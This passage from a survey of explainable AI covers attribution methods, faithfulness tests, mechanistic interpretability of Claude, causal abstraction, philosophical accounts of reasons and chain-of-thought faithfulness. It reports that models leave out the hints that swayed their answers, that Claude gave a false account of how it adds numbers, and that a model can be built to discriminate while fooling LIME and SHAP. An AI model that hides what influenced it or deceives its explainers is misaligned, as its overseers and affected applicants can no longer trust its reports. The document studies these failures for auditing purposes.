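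Much of this variation comes from the background cases that SHAP uses to fill in absent inputs. Hwang and colleagues drew 100 at random for each run, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. Other researchers have found that 1,000 cases give more consistent results but take more computing. Even with 100, a single run over 9,000 applicants took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Summarising the background data into a few typical cases also made the results more consistent. However, the resulting explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data, so getting similar results on every run isn't evidence that they are accurate.

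Patel's results are more reassuring about rankings. He trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then rounded their ages into bands before feeding them to the model, without retraining it. He used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 cases with and without the rounding, and reran each method on unchanged data to measure how much its scores varied by chance. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than chance under all six ways of forming the bands. LIME's did under only two, because its scores varied more from run to run. Yet the order of the inputs hardly changed under either method. The median rank correlation was above 0.979, and the top three inputs were typically the same.

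The two studies are compatible, since Patel altered one of twelve inputs while Hwang and colleagues redrew the whole background. Together they suggest that finding out whether a ranking is stable requires rerunning the method on the model in question. Some instability may be impossible to remove when inputs are correlated, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues.

The choice of model is another source of disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint covering 24 data sets, compared pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. The scores mostly agreed between models of the same type and disagreed mainly between types, such as tree-based and linear models.

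Here, "the same predictions" means only the same yes-or-no answers on the cases tested. Two models can give the same answers but compute different scores, or respond differently to the artificial mixtures that SHAP feeds them. Each set of attributions may then be faithful to its own model. A lender that explains its neural network's decisions using attributions from a simpler model could therefore mislead applicants, even if the simpler model matches every past decision.

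With images, the analyst also has to choose what replaces a removed patch. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested the effect of this choice on a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the patches and replaced them with, for example, a constant value, part of another image or the patch's own pixels, shuffled. Some of the resulting heatmaps contradicted each other. A standard grey square is particularly risky in radar images because a pixel's value has a physical meaning, so the network may process the square as a real measurement.

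*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares attributions with counterfactuals for language models that decide whether two records describe the same thing and then explain their answers. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, the inputs with the highest attributions had little overlap with those changed in the counterfactuals. Claude-4.6 showed more overlap. Little overlap is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that either explanation is false. Even in the loan case, the single top-ranked input isn't a counterfactual.

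*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. This could make models easier to explain, but methods can also agree on a wrong ranking, so faithfulness still has to be tested separately.

### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

For most real networks, no list of correct attributions exists. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and each of their tests can mislead.

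The most common test of an attribution is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. A second test keeps only those inputs and checks that the output stays the same. In the loan case, an analyst using the first test would replace the applicant's low income with a high one. The lender would still refuse her because of her debt and short history, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that income was irrelevant and the attribution was false. The second test supports the attribution, since low income alone is enough for a refusal. The first test has this problem whenever two separate sets of facts are each sufficient for a decision.

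A measure called *infidelity* generalises the removal test. The analyst makes many changes to the case, adds up the scores of the changed inputs to predict each change's effect on the output, and averages the squared errors. No attribution can make perfect predictions for the lender's rule. Changing income or debt alone has no effect, so each would need a score of zero, but those scores would wrongly predict that changing both has no effect, when it reverses the decision.

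Removal also creates unrealistic inputs. If a network's output changes when half of an X-ray turns grey, that may only mean that the network wasn't trained on such images. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy by Hooker and colleagues called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher removes the top-ranked inputs from all the training data, trains a new model and checks whether its accuracy falls further than it does when inputs are removed at random. The new model has been trained on incomplete data, but it is a different model and might infer a missing income from a person's profession. Its accuracy would then stay high even though the original model relied on income. Retraining is also expensive, and outsiders usually can't do it.

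A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness in the explanations themselves. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate against real people while showing no bias on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then fail to reveal the discrimination, and a removal test that uses similar artificial cases might miss it too.

Another approach, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), is to damage the model on purpose. They replaced a network's learned settings with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that hardly changes can't reflect what the network learned. In a second version of the test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, guided backpropagation,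 which had done well on other measures, was among the methods whose heatmaps did not depend on the model's settings.

This test would catch a method that printed "income" for every refusal, but passing it proves little, because a method that computed meaningless scores from the network's settings would also pass. Failing it may not be conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task and the data. The paper tested guided backpropagation on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. The method passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and something visibly different for a random one.

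The most direct test is to compare the attribution with a rule the researcher already knows. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who planted telltale words in the training data, verified that the trained model used them, and then checked whether the explanation method ranked them near the top. The verification is essential because a network may ignore a planted clue, and a faithful method would then rank it low. Success shows only that the method can find the kind of clue that was planted.

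Knowing the right answer to a task doesn't tell us which rule the model used. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) used synthetic mammograms in which they knew the exact position of every lesion. They measured how well two kinds of heatmap matched those positions, and Ablation CAM did much better than Eigen CAM. They call this match plausibility and treat fidelity to the model separately. If a network had learned to detect lesions from some artefact elsewhere in the image, a heatmap centred on the lesion would score well on plausibility but misrepresent what the network had used.

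Knowing the lender's full rule isn't enough to determine a single correct attribution, because attributions also depend on the baseline. An analyst who scored explanations of the refusal against 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would mark down a method that correctly computed 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9 from a different baseline. The comparison is fair only if the reference uses the same baseline as the method.

Shapley values may also fail to describe how the system reached a particular decision, because they depend only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Two programs that always make the same decisions therefore get the same shares. Debt and credit history each get 1/6 even if the lender's program stops at this applicant's low income without reading them.

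## How the decision was computed inside the model

Shapley values can't distinguish a program that stops at a low income from one that reads the whole file, so someone has to look inside the program. They can read the code if a person wrote it, but for a neural network they have to work out what its numerical settings do together, which researchers call *mechanistic interpretability*.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the information a network represents from how the network transforms and combines it to produce an output. To explain how a network combines information, researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. Another option is to describe the network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states, as researchers did in the 1990s for networks that read a sentence word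 by word.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

An *attribution graph* is a map of the steps by which a language model produced a particular output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. In the second paper's introductory example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

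Examining individual neurons doesn't show how the model computed its decision, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers that process information at each word. The training penalised imitation errors and having many units active at once. The second network's units are internal features, many of which stand for something recognisable, such as Texas. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical word or word fragment.

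Afroogh and colleagues object to this kind of second model, and their worry is justified here. In a smaller test model, the best replacement network chose the same next word as the original in only half of the cases, from a set that excluded the easiest ones. To correct the mismatch for one prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back in as separate items that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model takes information from. The patched replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output through different steps.

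The next step is to calculate how strongly each internal feature affects the others. With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

a(s) is how active *s* is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t*. If "Dallas" had an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "Texas", it would contribute 2 to the input of "Texas". The total input to a feature is the sum of these contributions, including those from the uninterpreted errors.

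Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm removes the features and connections that have little influence on the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then read samples of text on which each remaining feature is active, label it, and group features that play similar roles. They group them by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough, so the simplified diagrams in the papers depend partly on their judgement.

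For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". But the graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

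A medical example is closer to the decisions that people want explained. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking her about visual disturbances. In the graph, the details of her case activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. Her pregnancy contributed most to this activation, followed by her blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

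A doctor could have learned from an attribution over the inputs that pregnancy and blood pressure mattered. The graph also shows the diagnosis that connects them to the advice, and a doctor can check that diagnosis. This was a textbook case, but in a harder one, about a man with signs of heart failure, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

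### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and in it a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give the correct answer, 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

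Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing parts of each path. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98, which was still roughly the right size but ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such neat patterns.

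When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. The explanation was plausible, since it described the method people learn at school, but it was unfaithful to what the model had computed. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its data but learned to add by a separate process. One sum can't show how often a model's written reasoning misleads in this way.

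The model also used the last-digit feature in unexpected places, such as when completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998. A graph for one prompt can therefore reveal a mechanism that the model uses elsewhere, which an explanation of a single decision in terms of its inputs can't do.

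### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own rough judgement, and the published examples come from the successes. They say that even in the successful cases they uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Tests of the method gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. Some interventions are weaker evidence than they look, because the way the researchers carry them out guarantees part of the predicted effect on other features.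 Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output, such as its answer changing to "Sacramento".

The original graphs also left attention patterns unexplained. They could show what information the model took from an earlier word, but not why it attended to that word. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly explained these patterns through the internal features that interact to produce them.

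A lender couldn't use this method for routine refusals, because a trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand a graph, plus time for the interventions, and three times in four may learn little from it. It is better suited to investigating a few puzzling or important decisions. If a researcher found no discriminatory step in a graph, that would be weak evidence that the model had none, because there is a good chance that the method missed it. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety audits.

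### Which internal representations a model can put into words

The addition example shows a computation that the model didn't report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model can report. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a pattern of activity in each layer for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It does so by measuring how small changes in that layer affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word:

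J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activity in layer ℓ at word position *t*, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts because they wanted patterns that dispose the model to say a word in many contexts, not ones that happen to lead to it in a single context.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

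They then split the model's representation of each concept into two parts, one built from at most 16 of these word patterns and the other containing the remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. With both changes scaled to the same size, swapping the word-pattern part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from reactivating the word patterns in later layers, the effect of swapping it fell to zero.

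Most of the model's representation of a concept has almost no direct influence on what the model reports about that concept. The model can also use a property that isn't ready for report. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. It continued with one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear near the top of the lens output until they asked which part of speech came next. A question about a decision may therefore bring up representations that were not available for report when the model made it.

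With the reportable part suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In another test, the model copied out an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2, and the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one. A list of words like this is easier to read than an attribution graph, but it doesn't establish that one step led to the other. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single item of the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

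### Matching a network to a simple algorithm

Instead of starting from the network and trying to work out its algorithm, as they do with an attribution graph, researchers using *causal abstraction* propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. In the definition by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) paraphrase in *Evaluating Explanations*, the researcher divides the network's parts into groups and assigns a group to each variable in the algorithm. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable and making the matching change to its group always have corresponding effects.

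Suppose the lender's neural network makes the same decisions as the rule. An analyst proposes that the network first computes whether an applicant has low debt or a long credit history, and then approves the applicant if she also has a high income. The analyst believes that a particular neuron holds the result of the first step.

To test this, the analyst picks two people whom the network refuses. Both have a short history, but Ann has a high income and high debt, while Ben has a low income and low debt. The analyst runs the network on Ben's file and records the neuron's activity. Then she runs it on Ann's file, but overwrites the neuron with Ben's value. The matching swap in the algorithm combines Ann's high income with Ben's "yes" from the first step, so the algorithm approves her. If the network now approves Ann too, it has passed this test, and the approval can't be a copy of either original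 decision because both were refusals.

The usual measure, *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The eight kinds of applicant allow 64 swaps, including swaps of a file with itself, and a perfect match requires agreement on all of them. Researchers usually have to test a random sample of swaps when they study real networks.

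A wrong account can still get a high score. Suppose the neuron holds only "low debt", and the credit history reaches the output by another route. The analyst's account is then wrong, but 56 of the 64 swaps still succeed, including the one with Ann and Ben, for an IIA of 87.5%. Half of the 64 swaps couldn't have failed, because they run the network on the file of someone with a low income, whom it refuses whatever the neuron's value. Among the 12 swaps that should change the decision, the network matches the algorithm in only 6.

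### When too many explanations fit

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit in it.

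Researchers found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after the rest of the network was removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. The researchers also tested two algorithms by causal abstraction and found that both matched the network perfectly, with 159 ways of locating them in it. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

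Some of these explanations can be true together, because a network with spare capacity may contain several circuits that are each sufficient for its behaviour, just as there were two sufficient reasons to refuse the applicant. But redundancy doesn't explain how a single circuit can have hundreds of conflicting interpretations.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) also object that almost any algorithm fits the network if a researcher may match the two in any way she likes. In the loan network, for example, an unrestricted mapping could decode the kind of applicant from the network's activity, then look up what the proposed algorithm would compute for that applicant. After a swap, it could set the activity to any pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The score would be perfect, but the mapping would have performed the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

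Allowing only simple mappings, for instance from each variable to a few neurons or to one direction in the network's activity, blocks the trick. But the explanation is then reliable only if networks store information that simply. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single explanation, because Méloux and colleagues matched variables only to groups of whole neurons and still found many.

Another reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different entities but make the same predictions. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the lender's network used her credit history if it did according to one successful explanation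 and didn't according to another.

Another reply is to make the test stricter. Full causal abstraction requires an account of every part of the network, and researchers could demand causal evidence that the parts they left out don't matter. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts is less promising. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a rival. They concede that their networks differ drastically from large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

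### Choosing between rival accounts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a dispute between two research teams that had published conflicting explanations of what appeared to be the same model. They propose to settle such disputes with *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must first qualify as mechanistic, which means it must concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain without gaps and make testable predictions. They would then use the virtues, which they take from four traditions in the philosophy of science, to rank the explanations that qualify.

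| Virtue | What it rewards | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the observations behind it | P(x \| E) |
| Precision | Makes narrow, risky predictions | Expected value of log P(x \| E) if E is true |
| Co-explanation | Accounts for observations jointly, beyond each one alone | log [P(x \| E) / ∏ P(xᵢ \| E)] |
| Prior | Fits background knowledge B | P(E \| B) |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction | E does not imply a contradiction |
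| Simplicity | Needs few entities or a short description | Number of entities, or length in bits |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts new observations y | P(y \| E) |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse with any small change | Local maximum of log P(x \| E) − k(E) |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | None |

In the table, *E* is the explanation, *x* is the set of observations, xᵢ is a single observation, and *k* is a measure of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also split precision into how well an explanation constrains single observations and how well it unifies many. They consider the most important properties to be simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

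They test the list on an extreme case, the complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is perfectly accurate, precise and causal, but it is as complicated as the network, predicts nothing new and treats every input separately. They consider it a valid but poor explanation, and judging it by the list leads to the same conclusion.

The sum 36 + 59 is a harder test because two explanations both give 95. The model's own explanation is that it carries the 1, and the other is that it uses two parallel paths. Carrying is simpler and works for numbers of any length, so choosing by simplicity would favor that explanation even though it is false.

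The interventions support the two-path account over carrying. If the model carried the 1, disturbing the last digits should also disturb its estimate of the sum's size, but Ameisen and colleagues found that the estimate stayed mostly intact. The answer to 39 + 59 doesn't distinguish the accounts, because both give 98. A defender of carrying could add that the model keeps a separate rough estimate, but an account that needs such patches is easy to vary. The two-path account also does well on co-explanation, because the same last-digit feature helps explain the date of a *Polymer* article.

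It has flaws too, since it doesn't predict the answer of 91 and its labels are loose enough that a researcher could change "near 92" to "near 93" without anyone noticing. On balance it is still preferable, mainly for its fruitfulness. That judgment doesn't use the formulas, because they require a probability for each observation and "the model estimates the size of the sum" doesn't provide one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers still lack a suitable measure of simplicity for such explanations.

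The most promising existing method, in their view, is *compact proofs*, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how well the network performs. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. An analyst can always prove that the lender's network follows the rule by running it on all eight kinds of applicant. If she understands the network well enough to show that a low income alone forces a refusal, she can cover four of the eight in one step. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees like this for much larger models.

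## Whether a system has reasons and can state them

A loan officer who refuses an applicant can usually state her reasons, and nobody expects her to describe what her neurons were doing. Language models can also write down reasons for their decisions. To check whether those really were the model's reasons, we first need to know what "reason" means, and philosophers use the word for three different things.

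### Three things called a reason

A *normative reason* is a fact that favours or disfavours an act. If people on low incomes often fail to repay loans, an applicant's low income is a normative reason to refuse her one. A *motivating reason* is a consideration someone acted on, even if it was false or irrelevant. Suppose the applicant earns a lot, but a clerk mistyped her income as a low figure and the loan officer refused her because of it. The officer's motivating reason was that her income was low. Since that was false, it wasn't a normative reason to refuse her.

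An *explanatory reason* is any fact that accounts for the act, whether or not the person had it in mind. The clerk's mistake is an explanatory reason for this refusal. It wasn't the officer's motivating reason, since she didn't know about it, and it didn't justify the refusal.

Attributions and circuits supply explanatory reasons, but when a lender's letter or a chatbot's reply says "because", readers tend to assume that a motivating reason follows. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) places motivating reasons between explanation and justification, because they explain an act by what the agent thought counted in its favour. If a system has motivating reasons, they are therefore useful to anyone who has to judge its decisions.

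### Whether a system can act on a reason

Baum and colleagues think a system can have reasons. On their functional view, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. The lender's program has the information that the applicant's income is low and rejects her application because of it, so her low income is its motivating reason. The program needn't be aware of anything. It reasons only in the sense that it is disposed to reach certain conclusions from certain premises.

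The usual definition of a motivating reason seems to require more, namely that the agent sees the reason as counting in favour of the act. A program that compares two numbers doesn't see anything as favouring anything. On this stricter view, the refusal has explanatory reasons but no motivating ones, and talk of the program's reasons is a figure of speech. A critic can add that the functional view gives reasons even to a thermostat, which turns on the heating because the room is cold. A defender could accept this, but then having reasons doesn't show that a system understands its decisions. People habitually explain behaviour by its purpose, so the fact that it feels natural to talk about a program's reasons is weak evidence that it has them.

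One can also leave open whether a system has reasons. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as if it were a moral agent without claiming that it is one. That may be enough for someone who only has to check a decision, since she needs to know what information made the difference, whether or not we call that information a reason.

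A more basic difficulty is that a reason has to be about something. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and what it means about her that one neuron in the middle of the network output the number 13,483. The bank replies that no single neuron's output means anything by itself, and that the same program, trained on other data, could have estimated people's political affiliation instead.

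Cappelen and Dever argue that what an AI system's states mean depends on its relations to the outside world, such as its causal history, and not only on its internal computations. If they are right, nobody can work out a network's reasons from its computations alone. The problem is mild for inputs, because the bank knows which number stands for Lucie's income, but it is much harder for the values the network computes between input and output.

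Baum and colleagues acknowledge three obstacles to finding a network's reasons. The network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, the process may be spread over so many artificial neurons that nobody can find it, or people may be unable to understand it even if they find it. They reply that the reasons people give for their own actions also simplify a far more complex process. An analyst could build a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations in similar cases, as LIME does, and attribute reasons to the simpler system.

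This reply is in tension with their requirement that a reason explanation cite what actually contributed to the output. The substitute, like any simpler stand-in for a lender's network, can match every recommendation but reach it for different reasons. Approximation is harmless if it leaves out minor reasons, but not if it adds reasons the system never used.

### Why an overseer needs the system's reasons

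Baum and colleagues want reason explanations because they want someone to be morally responsible for decisions made with AI. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black applicant, last because of her race and gender. If the system works alone, perhaps nobody is to blame. Many people contributed to it, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this result, and the system may even be the least biased one anyone could have built. They conclude that a human should often make the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation, with exceptions for cases such as extreme time pressure or low stakes.

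Giving the final say to Herbert, the personnel manager, isn't enough. On a standard philosophical view, people are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If Herbert rejects April because an accredited system recommended it, he knows he is rejecting her but can't know he is discriminating against her. He would learn this from an explanation that cited her race, and might at least suspect it from one that cited her university, hobbies and postcode.

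Cases where Herbert and the system disagree are even harder. Suppose Herbert had put April among the top three applicants, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system left her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so any choice he makes is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues see a dilemma, because without explanations the system's advice is pointless when Herbert agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he doesn't.

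The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. A second opinion that agrees can justify more confidence, and a system's good track record can justify deferring to it. Baum and colleagues accept the point about track records in some cases, but reply that Herbert's record may be just as good as the system's, and that in hiring it is hard to tell whether anyone has chosen well.

To settle a disagreement with the system, Herbert has to know what they disagree about. It may be the facts, such as how much work experience April has, or which decision the facts support and how strongly. A useful reason explanation therefore gives the main considerations on each side, their strength, and any facts that weaken or cancel other reasons. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The bribe may cancel her degree as a reason to hire her, and it may count against her as a sign of poor integrity.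 If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended her without the bribe, he can't tell which role the bribe played, and he may agree with one and not the other.

In the lender's rule, for example, if an applicant has a high income, a long credit history cancels high debt as a reason to refuse the loan. A loan officer who wanted to challenge the rule would need to know this, but neither a Shapley value for credit history nor a single counterfactual would reveal it.

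All of this assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones. If the system rejected April because of her race but cited her lack of experience, Herbert would check her experience and might find it a little short. He would be no more able to tell that he was discriminating than if he had received no explanation, and he would have less reason to suspect it.

### GRACE, a system built to decide by explicit reasons

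One way to guarantee that a system's stated reasons are real is to make the system compute with them. Jahn, Baum and colleagues propose an architecture called GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) that wraps an existing AI agent in three modules. A *moral module* works out which types of conduct are permissible. A *decision-making module*, which contains the original agent, chooses the action that best serves its goal within those limits. A *guard* blocks any action that doesn't fit a permissible type. A *moral advisor*, either a person or a committee, corrects the system case by case and gives reasons for each correction.

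The moral module holds a theory with three parts, written ⟨R, D, <⟩. R is the set of considerations that can serve as reasons, D is a set of *defaults* that link each consideration to a type of conduct, and < ranks the defaults in case they conflict. Unlike a strict rule, a default can lose to a stronger one without disappearing from the theory. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that ends up with three defaults:

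| Default | Consideration | Conduct it favours | Takes priority over |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Information is private | Protect it | Neither |
| δ₂ | The patient has expressed a wish | Follow it | δ₁ |
| δ₃ | Harm is foreseeable | Report the risk | δ₁ |

At first the therapist system has only δ₁ and δ₂. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so δ₁ applies, and the system protects the information and takes no action. The moral advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the module adds δ₃ and ranks it above δ₁. If the system later decides to phone for help, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

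GRACE can faithfully state why it ruled out a type of conduct, because it cites the defaults it used. MYCIN's trace was faithful in the same way. GRACE may also share MYCIN's weakness, since "private information should be protected" doesn't explain why privacy matters.

The explanation also fails to cover the choice people would most want explained. Suppose the patient adds that nobody should intervene. Now δ₂ and δ₃ conflict, neither has priority, and the moral module permits both reporting the risk and respecting his wish. The original agent, which may be an opaque neural network, then chooses between them. If it stays silent, his family can learn why silence was permissible but not why the system chose it. The defaults also don't explain how the system recognised a message as a sign of foreseeable harm.

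Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations but have not yet evaluated the full architecture. They still need to measure how much it reduces performance, how reliably it satisfies its constraints, and how good its justifications are.

### Catching a language model with a hint

Most language models have no moral module to inspect. They state their reasons in their replies and in their *chain of thought*, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. A researcher can test this text by giving the model a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether the text mentions that reason.

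She first asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer. Then she asks the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably made the difference, so it is an explanatory reason for the new answer. She then reads the chain of thought. If it argues for B on other grounds and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the decision. The usual measure is

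faithfulness rate = cases in which the model acknowledges the hint / cases in which the hint changed its answer

The test is clever because the researcher doesn't need to understand the model's internals. But it covers only the influence she planted, and a mention of the hint doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Some switched answers may also be accidental, since almost any added text can change a low-confidence answer.

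Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answers followed a pattern, or attributed a suggested answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards those the cues favoured, but their written explanations didn't mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long chains of thought, with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

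Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. He asked 498 questions from two standard tests, with and without hints, in 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Models acknowledged a hint about someone's opinion only 53.9% of the time.

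Young also found, using keywords, that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. He suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer, as a refused applicant normally would, learns much less than someone who sees the chain of thought.

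Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested eleven models from several companies in December 2025. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among models with a substantial number of trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with Young's or Chen's because they include trials in which the model ignored the hint, and a model that reaches the right answer without using the hint isn't hiding anything by not mentioning it.

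When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the original question was still in front of the models when Mehta asked, so they could have found the hint by looking again. Their answers show that they can identify the hint but don't establish that they had it in mind earlier.

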